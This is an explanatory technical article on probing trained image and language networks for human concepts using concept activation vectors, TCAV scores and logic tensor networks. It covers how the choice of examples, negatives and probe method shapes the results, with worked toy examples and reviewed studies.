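# Probing trained neural networks for human concepts with concept activation vectors and logic

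## What it means to look for a concept in a trained network

Concept probing methods test whether a trained neural network represents a property that people can name, and whether the network's output depends on it. The property might be "striped", "female" or "in the past tense". It counts as a concept if people can give examples of it, whether or not anyone trained the network to label it.

Much of the work on images goes back to an example in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which examined classifiers that sort photographs into classes such as "zebra" and "fire engine". "Striped" was not one of the classes. The question of whether such a classifier "knows" what stripes are is too vague to test. It could label zebra photographs correctly by using any mixture of stripes, manes, four legs and the dry grass that zebras tend to stand on.

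### Layers, scores and formulas

An image enters the network as a list of pixel values. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron, or unit. A layer with 500 units turns every image into a point in a 500-dimensional space. The last layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights used in all these computations, and a concept probe does not change them.

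Probing with concept activation vectors relies mainly on gradients and linear classifiers. The gradient of a class score measures how fast the score changes as each activation rises. If the gradient of the zebra score for a photograph is (3, 0), then raising the first activation by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the score, and raising the second by the same amount adds nothing. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total, w·a + b, is above zero. Its boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the weight vector w is perpendicular to it. A probe is usually a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a concept. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction of w, which points from examples without the concept towards examples with it.

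In logic, a predicate is a symbol that is true or false of a thing, so stripe(x) is true if x is striped. An implication, A → B, is false only when A is true and B is false, so zebra(x) → stripe(x) is false only for a zebra without stripes. The symbol ∀, read "for all", extends a formula to every item in a collection. Applying such formulas to a network requires a grounding, which attaches each symbol to a computation. For example, zebra(x) can be attached to the network's zebra output and stripe(x) to a probe. Because probes and outputs vary by degree, the truth values do too, ranging from 0 to 1.

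### Encoded, used and related

The question of whether a network "knows" stripes can now be split into three. Stripes may be encoded, meaning that a probe can predict them from the activations better than suitable controls allow. They may be used, meaning that changing their representation inside the network changes the output. They may also be related to other concepts, meaning that a formula such as ∀x: zebra(x) → stripe(x) holds over some set of images.

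A toy network shows that a layer can encode a concept that the output doesn't use. The layer has two activations, one that rises with dry grass and one that rises with stripes. The zebra score is 4 × grass − 2, which doesn't depend on the stripes activation, and a positive score means "zebra".

| Image | Grass | Stripes | Zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on open grassland | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
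| Zebra among bushes | 0.9 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Horse in a stable | 0.1 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Striped shirt | 0.0 | 1 | −2.0 |

The concept is encoded, because a probe that classifies an image as striped when the second activation exceeds 0.5 is right every time. But the network doesn't use the concept to compute the score. The gradient is (4, 0) everywhere, so setting the first zebra's stripe activation to 0 leaves the score at 2.0. The formula ∀x: zebra(x) → stripe(x) is still true of all four images, since every image the network labels "zebra" happens to be striped. Adding a photograph of a plain horse on grassland would make the formula false without any change to the network, because the network would label the horse "zebra".

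This matters for interpreting logical queries. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) treats the truth value of the zebra–stripe implication as an insight into how important stripes are for the zebra output. That interpretation would be wrong in the toy network, because the formula describes which answers occur together on the chosen images, and establishing importance requires an intervention.

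Trained networks also encode information they don't need for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave a network the task of deciding whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c carried no information about the answer, but a probe could still detect its presence well above chance. They also tested this on real language, by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes for tense were still 78 to 83 per cent accurate, against 50 per cent for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word representations trained beforehand on other text. Without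 them, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, still above guessing.

A network can also use information that a probe recovers only weakly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black squares and rectangles. The network divides a picture into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each. Huang and Chang copied the activations of one object from a picture with two objects into the network's run on a picture with only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though a probe could recover the count from such patches only weakly. In the final layers, a probe recovered the count more than 90 per cent of the time, but copying had no effect. They saw this pattern across 20 pairs of pictures, but tested only one network on an artificial dataset. Their probe was also linear and read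 a single patch; a more flexible probe, or one that read several patches together, might have recovered more.

Results for language models are similar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that many of the features a probe relies on have little to do with the model's answers. Removing features important to both the probe and the output flipped true-or-false answers substantially more often than removing the same number of features important only to the probe.

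Testing whether a network uses a signal requires editing its activations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns networks that control robots, illustrates this with a red mug on a table. A probe may read the mug's height from the activations. If the network uses that signal, editing the activations to encode a greater height should make the robot move as it would for a mug at that height. Even if it does, the edit can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. For this reason, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat causal relevance and causal role as separate claims.

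In one sense, the pixels already contain everything a network could encode about an image. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as rows of computer code. The code has at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the picture. Formally, if Z is computed from Y and Y from X, then Z cannot have more information about X than Y has: I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Layers therefore cannot add information about the image. Yet probes for the object classes improved with depth in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, where their error fell from 99 per cent at the pixels to 31 per cent at the last block. So a probe measures whether information is in a form that a simple classifier can read. The definition of "encoded" mentions controls because even an untrained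 network can produce such a form. On handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probe error from 8 to 2 per cent.

### Why concepts, and not pixels or neurons

A saliency map explains the zebra label pixel by pixel, marking the pixels to which the class score is most sensitive. Kim and colleagues object that each map covers only one picture, so a person has to look through many to conclude anything about zebras in general, and that the person cannot choose which concept the map is about. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean that the network is responding to the stripes, the colour or the outline of the body. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, accept that logical relations between pixel values could be precise, but expect them to be too complicated to use, and prefer to apply logic to objects, shapes and colours.

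Some single neurons, or units, match things that have names. Network dissection measures this match by comparing the part of an image where a unit is active with the part that people have outlined as, say, a head, and dividing the overlap by the combined area. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews later work, which found that weighted combinations of units represented concepts better than single units did, and that a single unit often fitted a compound such as "(water or river) and not blue" better than any one word. Hu and colleagues add that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to its importance for the task. They compare this with a neuroscience finding that task information could still be read from groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex after researchers had excluded the individually selective ones.

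Individual neurons may still represent concepts. In an image-generating network, for example, removing the units that matched "tree" produced scenes with fewer trees. A linear probe over a whole layer can capture a concept whether it is spread across many neurons or sits in just one, in which case all the other weights are zero.

### Where the methods come from

Linear probes and Logic Tensor Networks were introduced separately in 2016. Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on each layer of a frozen network and compared them to thermometers. These probes mostly predicted the network's own classes, but Alain and Bengio noted that probes could predict any other factor in the same way. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) designed *Logic Tensor Networks* to learn from data and logical statements at once. A Logic Tensor Network (LTN) gives each formula a truth value between 0 and 1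 and adjusts its groundings to make the formulas as true as possible. They demonstrated it on 14 imaginary people, using partial facts about who smoked, who had cancer and who was friends with whom, along with general rules such as "friends of smokers smoke" that the facts did not fully obey.

Kim and colleagues (2017) used probes to study concepts that users choose. They took the probe's direction as the concept activation vector (CAV) and measured how a class score changes with a small step along it. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family on GoogLeNet, an image classifier like those Kim and colleagues studied, and used the probes as predicates in a logic tensor network (LTN). Their 2024 article presents the same experiment alongside work on fairness between groups of people.

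### The assumption that a concept is a direction

A CAV can stand for a concept only if the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Researchers call the general form of this idea the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction, and in its weak version, some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong version. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others place numbers along a spiral. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. The survey proposes limiting the claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature alone can determine how well a linear probe works. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent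 accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 per cent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the wider field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A concept may also occupy one or more regions of activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, imagine a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras perfectly. Put tigers at the point (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. To classify tigers and zebras as striped, a linear probe would need w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which together imply b > 0. To reject lions and cows, it would need w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which imply b < 0. A linear probe therefore misses the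 concept, even though the striped animals form two clear clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use a classifier with a curved boundary, which can find such clusters but doesn't give a single vector to step along.

Even a probe that separates its examples well may not have found a direction that holds for other kinds of image. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this on 46 image networks. They paired similar images that differed in one concept, such as a clean and a dirty kitchen, and checked whether the differences between their activations pointed the same way. Within one kind of image, the differences nearly always did, more consistently than those between random pairs. Whether a direction carried over to another kind of image depended on the concept. The direction from ancient to modern carried over in 81.7 per cent of the comparisons,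 from clean to dirty in 51.8 per cent, and from dry to wet in only 18.3 per cent. Networks trained to match images with captions did better than those trained only to predict class labels, as the zebra classifiers were. If stripes behave like dirt or wetness, a CAV trained on striped cloth may not match the direction that separates striped animals from plain ones.

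## Choosing the concept and its examples

Testing a network for the concept "striped" requires positive examples, which are images that show stripes, and negative examples, which are images that don't. As de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) explain in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, the dataset defines the concept by listing cases of it. The word "striped" plays no part in training the probe, so if every positive example is a zebra, the probe may well detect zebras rather than stripes.

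### Picking a concept

Most explanations use concepts that seem simpler than the class being explained. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed", for example, assumes that the network detects the bed first and works out the room from it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by comparing how easily classifiers learn concepts and classes. They used normalized average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a property above images without it, adjusted for how common the property is. The median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scene classes. "Bathroom" was easier to learn than any of the five main concepts that one method used to explain it, including "toilet" and "bathtub". The researchers recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

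The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the scene results came from a network trained to recognise scenes, while the concept results came from linear classifiers on a network trained for another task. Still, a concept that classifiers barely detect is a weak candidate for explaining a class that they detect easily.

### Where the positives come from

An image search is the quickest source of examples. Kim and colleagues used one to collect 30 pictures per concept for studying the class "dumbbell", and found that "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which an image generated from the network's representation of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

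Researchers also draw on Broden, a collection that combines four image datasets and labels nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and their parts, but they still need to look at the pictures. For *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) took most of their positive examples from Broden and gathered some by hand. Their pictures of anemones came from the "anemone fish" class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so a probe trained on them could be detecting the fish rather than the anemones.

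Concepts outside these collections need new labels, which *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) describes as costly and subjective. Existing labels can also be wrong. De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors rechecked the labels for 11 features, such as "yellow belly", in a widely used collection of bird photographs. They found that 18.2 per cent were wrong, and that 93.4 per cent of the errors marked a feature as present when the photograph didn't show it. Training on the original labels lowered probe accuracy by 13.1 per cent in relative terms. Across all their datasets, flipping 20 per cent of labels at random lowered it by only 9.3 per cent. One-sided errors may do more harm than random ones because they change what the positive examples have in common.

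### How many examples are enough

Kim and colleagues got usable results from 30 positive examples per concept, while Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used 150. To measure the effect of sample size, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on eight image networks. For concepts relevant to a network's task, accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at about 200 examples, half of them positive. With 250 examples, accuracy averaged 97.3 per cent of the highest value they measured. Concepts irrelevant to the task needed more examples and still gave worse results.

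The probes became slightly more accurate when the researchers enlarged some of the networks without changing the networks' accuracy much. In the two datasets that allowed the comparison, one of traffic signs and one of artificial trains, probes trained on the network's own training images did about as well as probes trained on images the network had not seen.

These results measure accuracy on new images from the same source as the probe's training images. If the positive training images share an irrelevant feature, the positive test images probably share it too. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with text. One language model generated all the paper's examples from the same prompt, and although the researchers tried to remove patterns that gave away the label, subtle ones may have remained in both the training and test sets.

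### What the negatives decide

The usual negatives are random images. They lack stripes, but they also lack anything else the positives happen to share. Suppose a tester collects ten photographs of striped things, nine taken on dry grass, and ten random photographs of plain things, two taken on grass. The tester uses the toy network described earlier, which has one activation for grass, one for stripes, and a zebra score of 4 × grass − 2. For simplicity, each activation is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

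A simple way to find a CAV is to subtract the average activations of the negatives from those of the positives. The positives average (0.9, 1) and the negatives (0.2, 0), so the CAV is (0.7, 1). An image's concept score is the sum of its activations weighted by the CAV. The last column of the table gives the scores for a second CAV, (0, 1), which comes from better negatives.

| Image | Grass | Stripes | Score with (0.7, 1) | Score with (0, 1) |
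|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grassland | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Striped shirt indoors | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Plain horse on grassland | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Plain shirt indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.885, halfway between the averages of the two groups, the first CAV classifies all four kinds of image correctly. Its accuracy therefore doesn't reveal that the vector stands for "striped, and probably on grass". But this flaw distorts the sensitivity measurement. Adding 0.01 × (0.7, 1) to the activations raises the grass activation by 0.007 and the zebra score by 0.028. The tester would conclude that the zebra class is sensitive to stripes, although stripes don't affect the zebra score in this network.

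Testing the CAV on plain things on grass, such as horses, lawns and football pitches, would reveal the problem. The horse in the table scores 0.7 and the plain shirt scores 0, though neither has stripes. If nine of the ten negatives are on grass, like the positives, the negatives' average becomes (0.9, 0) and the CAV becomes (0, 1). A step along this vector leaves the zebra score unchanged. Adding striped shirts and wallpaper to the positives would also help, by making grass less common among them.

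A trained linear classifier can do better here than subtracting averages, because it can learn from exceptions such as the striped shirt indoors. But if every positive were on grass and no negative were, both methods would give equal weight to grass and stripes. Collecting more random negatives wouldn't help either. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Four times as many negatives would therefore roughly halve the vector's typical deviation from its average, but in this example that average would still be (0.7, 1).

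Sorting new images by their similarity to the CAV can reveal such problems. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the training pictures wore suits or ties. Sorting plain photographs by the flawed "striped" vector would put the grassy ones first.

### Rival concepts as negatives

Negatives can also come from a competing concept. Kim and colleagues train a classifier to separate the activations of two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, and call the resulting vector a relative CAV. For stripes, the negatives can be dotted and meshed textures. Features that all the textures share, such as a close-up view of cloth, then have little effect on the CAV.

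A relative CAV tests something narrower than an ordinary CAV does. For stripes, it tests whether the class score rises as the activations become more striped and less dotted or meshed, which could happen because stripes raise the score or because dots or meshes lower it. Many of Kim and colleagues' results, including those on stripes and zebras, are comparisons of this kind.

### Entangled concepts

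In the grass example, the CAV encodes more than its label, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They define it by applying the vector for one concept to examples of another. The CAV v for "striped" is entangled with "grass" if a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v for every activation a⁺ from a grass image and every activation a⁻ from an image without grass. The flawed vector meets this condition among the plain images in the table, where the dot product is 0.7 with grass and 0 without it.

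A single exception violates the condition, so it is too strict for most real data. The cosine similarity between two CAVs is a more practical measure. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the flawed vector and the grass direction, (1, 0), is 0.7 ÷ √(0.7² + 1²), or about 0.57. A similarity matrix shows this number for every pair of concepts.

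To test the measure where they knew the right answer, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic image dataset. Each image shows four shapes, which vary in colour, texture, size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so an accurate network has to use the relevant properties. The researchers trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
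- In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours.
- In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

The similarity matrices reflected these differences. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept. Mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, often had negative similarities, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green".

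Entanglement also distorted the TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. For the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour, only "striped" and "triangle" scored highly across several layers in the first network. In the second, "red" did too. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used red. Colour may still have contributed slightly, but the link between the two vectors is the simpler explanation.

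The associations are less clear-cut in real photographs. In a network trained on ImageNet, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". "Hedge" was among them because many of its positive examples showed hedges beside a path or road. This kind of entanglement comes from the probe's examples, and is a separate problem from concepts occurring together in the images used to audit the network.

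### Position in the image

A CAV can also represent a concept in one part of the image. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if activations from images with the concept in one place always score higher than activations from images with it in another. To test for this in convolutional networks, which keep a separate list of activations for each region of the image, they calculate the length of the CAV's weights for each region. They call these lengths spatial norms. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, the spatial norms are 1 and 0, and nothing on the right of that layer affects the concept score.

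When the positive examples for a concept appeared on only one side, the CAV's spatial norms were high on roughly that side and close to zero elsewhere. In a network trained on position-dependent classes, the class "striped triangles on the left" had a high TCAV score for the "stripes on the left" CAV, but its score for "stripes on the right" was often indistinguishable from chance. Testers can therefore use one-sided CAVs to check whether a network treats the same pattern differently in different places, but a tester who makes one by accident could conclude that the network is insensitive to stripes in general.

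Even with varied positive examples, each "striped" CAV from the ImageNet network had its own spatial pattern, which changed with the randomly chosen negative examples. The patterns evened out when Nicolson and colleagues averaged 30 of them.

### Negatives in a melanoma test

Nicolson and colleagues also examined the use of CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis. An earlier study of this use had relied on data that was not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained a similar network to detect melanoma in another set of skin images. They tested 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular blood vessel patterns. They labelled three possible distractions themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept had 70 positive examples, and they repeated the training with 30 random sets of negative examples.

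With random negatives, the clinical probes were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, still below the 80 to 90 per cent they found for the distractions. The TCAV scores also looked medically sensible, since irregular features had high scores for melanoma and many of the clinical scores were consistent across layers.

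The similarity matrix suggested that these vectors didn't represent the concepts they were labeled with. With the "absent" negatives, concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for regular blood vessel patterns had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular patterns, and zero or negative similarity to all the others. A value of 0.11 is small, but opposites should be among the least similar pairs. The effect disappeared with random negatives, so Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the opposing concepts shared a negative set.

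CAVs for opposite concepts can point in similar directions when they share the same negative examples. Suppose that one activation measures how visible blood vessels are and another how irregular they are. Images without visible vessels average (0, 0), regular patterns (2, −1) and irregular patterns (2, 1). Using the images without visible vessels as negatives for both concepts gives the vectors (2, −1) and (2, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both mostly reflect whether vessels are visible. Contrasting the two patterns directly, as a relative CAV does, gives (0, −2) for "regular" and (0, 2) for "irregular", which depend only on regularity.

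Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could support meaningful TCAV scores, since one was barely accurate and the other didn't represent the intended concepts. The distractions were easier to probe, but the results were still inconclusive. The vector for dark borders gave most weight to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the training pictures made the probe more accurate but barely changed this bias. There was only weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners, and the scores for rulers were inconsistent across layers.

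### Changing the whole dataset

If the examples define the concept, two datasets may yield different vectors for the same label. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on a scene-classification network by training probes for 32 concepts on each of two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes worked reasonably well. On average, they scored a random image with the concept above one without it 92 per cent of the time for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock".

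Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences in the pictures are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. But low similarity doesn't prove that two vectors mean different things, because when a layer has far more activations than the probe has examples, many different directions can separate the same two groups.

The explanations also changed with the probe dataset. A simpler method, which explains classes by correlating them with labelled concepts, linked the class for hockey arenas to "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" when it used ADE20k, but to "plaything" and "road" when it used Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training images, and applying the explanation only to images like those in the probe dataset.

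In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) later examined how much of a probe's success comes from features that merely accompany the concept. They trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object, each with 50 positives and 50 negatives. For "horse", they then collected images without horses that the first probe had classified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from ordinary negatives. None of the second probe's positives contained a horse, so it could only learn what horse pictures have in common with the mistakes, such as grass. They repeated this for every object. On a test of the real concepts, the second probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones.

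The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for an object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Ordinary probes therefore appear to rely heavily on the same accompanying features. Maps of the image regions that contributed to their scores showed that the vector for "car" often drew on road and the one for "building" on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

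In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that didn't contain the object. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent, though the artificial look of the altered images may explain some of that fall. Probes trained with outlines of the objects relied less on backgrounds, but their accuracy was only 63 per cent on the original images and 59 per cent on the altered ones. Outlines also help little with a concept such as "greyscale image", which has no particular place in the picture.

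## Training a probe and testing whether the concept is encoded

The tester runs each positive and negative example image through the frozen network and records the activations at one layer. In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a grid with many channels, so the tester flattens it into one list. A 7 × 7 grid with 1,024 channels becomes 50,176 numbers. The tester sets some examples aside, trains a linear classifier on the rest and takes its weight vector as the CAV. Kim and colleagues held out one image for every three they trained on. Accuracy on the held-out examples helps show whether the layer encodes the concept.

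### Ways to compute the vector

Several methods produce such a vector. In the table, a is an example's list of activations, and t is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The average activations are m₊ for the positives, m₋ for the negatives and m for all the examples. The penalty λ‖w‖² discourages large weights, and the tester chooses its strength, λ.

| Method | How it finds the vector w | Best suited to |
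|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Minimises Σ log(1 + exp(−t(w·a + b))) + λ‖w‖² | Detecting a concept when a later step needs a probability |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Minimises Σ max(0, 1 − t(w·a + b)) + λ‖w‖² | Detecting a concept when a yes or no is enough |
| Difference of means (PatternCAV) | w = m₊ − m₋ | Finding a direction to step along |
| FastCAV | w = m₊ − m, scaled to length 1 | The same, across many concepts and layers |

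*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) showed that FastCAV is a rescaled difference of means. If the positives average (4, 2) and an equal number of negatives average (0, 0), the overall average is (2, 1). The difference of means is then (4, 2), and FastCAV before scaling is (2, 1), which points the same way. The main choice is therefore between taking averages and training a classifier.

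A classifier's weight vector can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to distractors, meaning variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept label. Suppose that stripes raise the first of two activations by 2 and leave the second unchanged. Brightness also varies, and it moves both activations together, so that among both striped and unstriped images each activation has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (2, 0), which matches the effect of stripes. The best linear classifier uses the weights (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second activation cancels much of the effect of brightness. If the activations are normally distributed, this classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the difference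 of means, but its weight vector points 39 degrees away from the concept direction.

The gap matters when the tester moves the activations along the vector. If a class score equals the second activation, stripes have no effect on it, but a step of 0.01 × (1, −0.8) still lowers the score by 0.008. The tester would then conclude that stripes count against the class.

Pahde and colleagues looked for this effect in images where they could add or remove the concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. The resulting change in the activations gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the SVM separated the examples better. Rescaling the activations beforehand brought the classifiers' vectors closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still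 the closest.

Their distractors average out because they are unrelated to the label, unlike the grass in the earlier example. The difference of means is therefore better for measuring sensitivity only if the positives and negatives are otherwise well matched. Computing both vectors takes little effort, and a low cosine similarity between them is a reason to recheck the examples.

Averaging is also much faster. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging with an SVM on large image networks, using 60 positive and 60 negative examples per concept. On ResNet50, the average time per vector fell from 135 seconds to about one second. Accuracy was 89 per cent, against 87 for the SVM, and the two methods' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. The SVM no longer separated the examples better, perhaps because 120 examples are too few to show which distractors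 to cancel among hundreds of thousands of activations.

Two other ways to build the vector are less common. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a study of abusive-language classifiers in which the vector was the average of only the positives, to avoid depending on random negatives. Such a vector also contains whatever all inputs have in common. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) pairs positives and negatives that lie opposite each other across the boundary between the groups, and finds the vector most similar to the differences within the pairs. In a small network for handwritten digits, a step along this vector nearly always raised the target digit's score more than a step along an ordinary CAV did. But the concepts tested were the network's own classes, unlike a concept such as "striped".

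### When no single direction will do

None of these methods works for a concept that occupies separate regions, as in the earlier example with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept activation regions use closeness instead. The closeness of two points can be measured as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the positives minus its average closeness to the negatives.

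With one example of each animal, a tiger has a closeness of 1 to itself, almost 0 to the zebra and 0.018 to the lion and the cow. The density at the tiger is therefore about 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. It is also 0.48 at the zebra, and −0.48 at the lion and the cow, so its sign correctly identifies the striped animals. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit an SVM that uses this kind of closeness, which avoids comparing each new image with every example.

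On networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, a probe with a curved boundary was substantially more accurate on held-out examples than a linear probe. Both were trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The difference was largest in the last layers, which have fewer activations, making it harder for a flat boundary to separate a few hundred examples.

They also replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region. Across classes and concepts, this share correlated with the true proportion of images showing the concept at 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for TCAV scores. This is good evidence that the probe finds the concept, but weaker evidence against TCAV, which is meant to measure whether the network uses the concept.

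### Accuracy on new images

High accuracy on the training examples does not show that a layer encodes the concept. Suppose a tester has 60 examples and a layer with 1,024 activations. The probe classifies every example correctly if w·a + b equals +1 for each positive and −1 for each negative. This gives 60 equations in 1,025 unknowns, the 1,024 weights in w and the constant b. The equations have a solution for any set of labels unless the examples' activation vectors are affinely dependent, as they would be if two were identical. A linear probe can therefore fit any of the 2⁶⁰ possible labellings perfectly, including one chosen by coin toss, just as it can fit the label "striped".

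In a plane, a line can separate any three points that don't all lie on one line, however they are labelled, but it fails for some labellings of four, as it did for the striped animals. In 1,024 dimensions, the limit rises from three examples to 1,025, far more than most testers collect for a concept.

Held-out images avoid this problem, but a small number of them leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the probe classifies 34 of 40 new images correctly, which is 85 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion p from n cases, runs between

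(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 40, this gives 0.82 ± 0.11, or about 71 to 93 per cent. If the probe had got 340 of 400 right, the interval would be 81 to 88 per cent.

Since the whole interval is above 50 per cent, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in which 40 images were drawn. It doesn't account for how the result might change with a different training set, or for the possibility that the probe relies on grass that appears in both the training and test images. The interval is also too favourable if the tester tried a dozen layers and reported the best one, unless they chose that layer using other images.

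The 50 per cent baseline assumes groups of equal size. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) warn that accuracy can mislead when the sizes are very unequal. With 5 striped images and 95 plain ones, a probe that labels every image plain is 95 per cent accurate. Averaging its accuracy on the two groups gives 50 per cent, the same as chance.

### Controls for luck, inputs and architecture

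Beating 50 per cent does not show that the network has learned the concept, because a probe can succeed for other reasons.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's accuracy could be due to luck. The tester reassigns the labels at random, repeats the whole procedure and records the new accuracy. If none of 999 shuffled runs reaches 34 out of 40, the probability of reaching that score by chance is about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of Crabbé and van der Schaar's probes passed a test of this kind, and the exceptions came from two layers of the bird network. But shuffling can't detect a shortcut. It breaks the labels' link to grass as well as to stripes, so a probe that detects grass instead of stripes would also pass.

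Random features, which replace each image's activations with a list of random numbers, test for leaks and memorisation. A probe can't learn anything about new images from these numbers, so an accuracy well above 50 per cent suggests a fault, such as the same photograph appearing in both the training and test sets. With language, a probe trained on real activations has a higher accuracy to beat because words recur. If every occurrence of "dog" gets the same random list, a probe can learn that "dog" is usually a noun without any information about the sentence.

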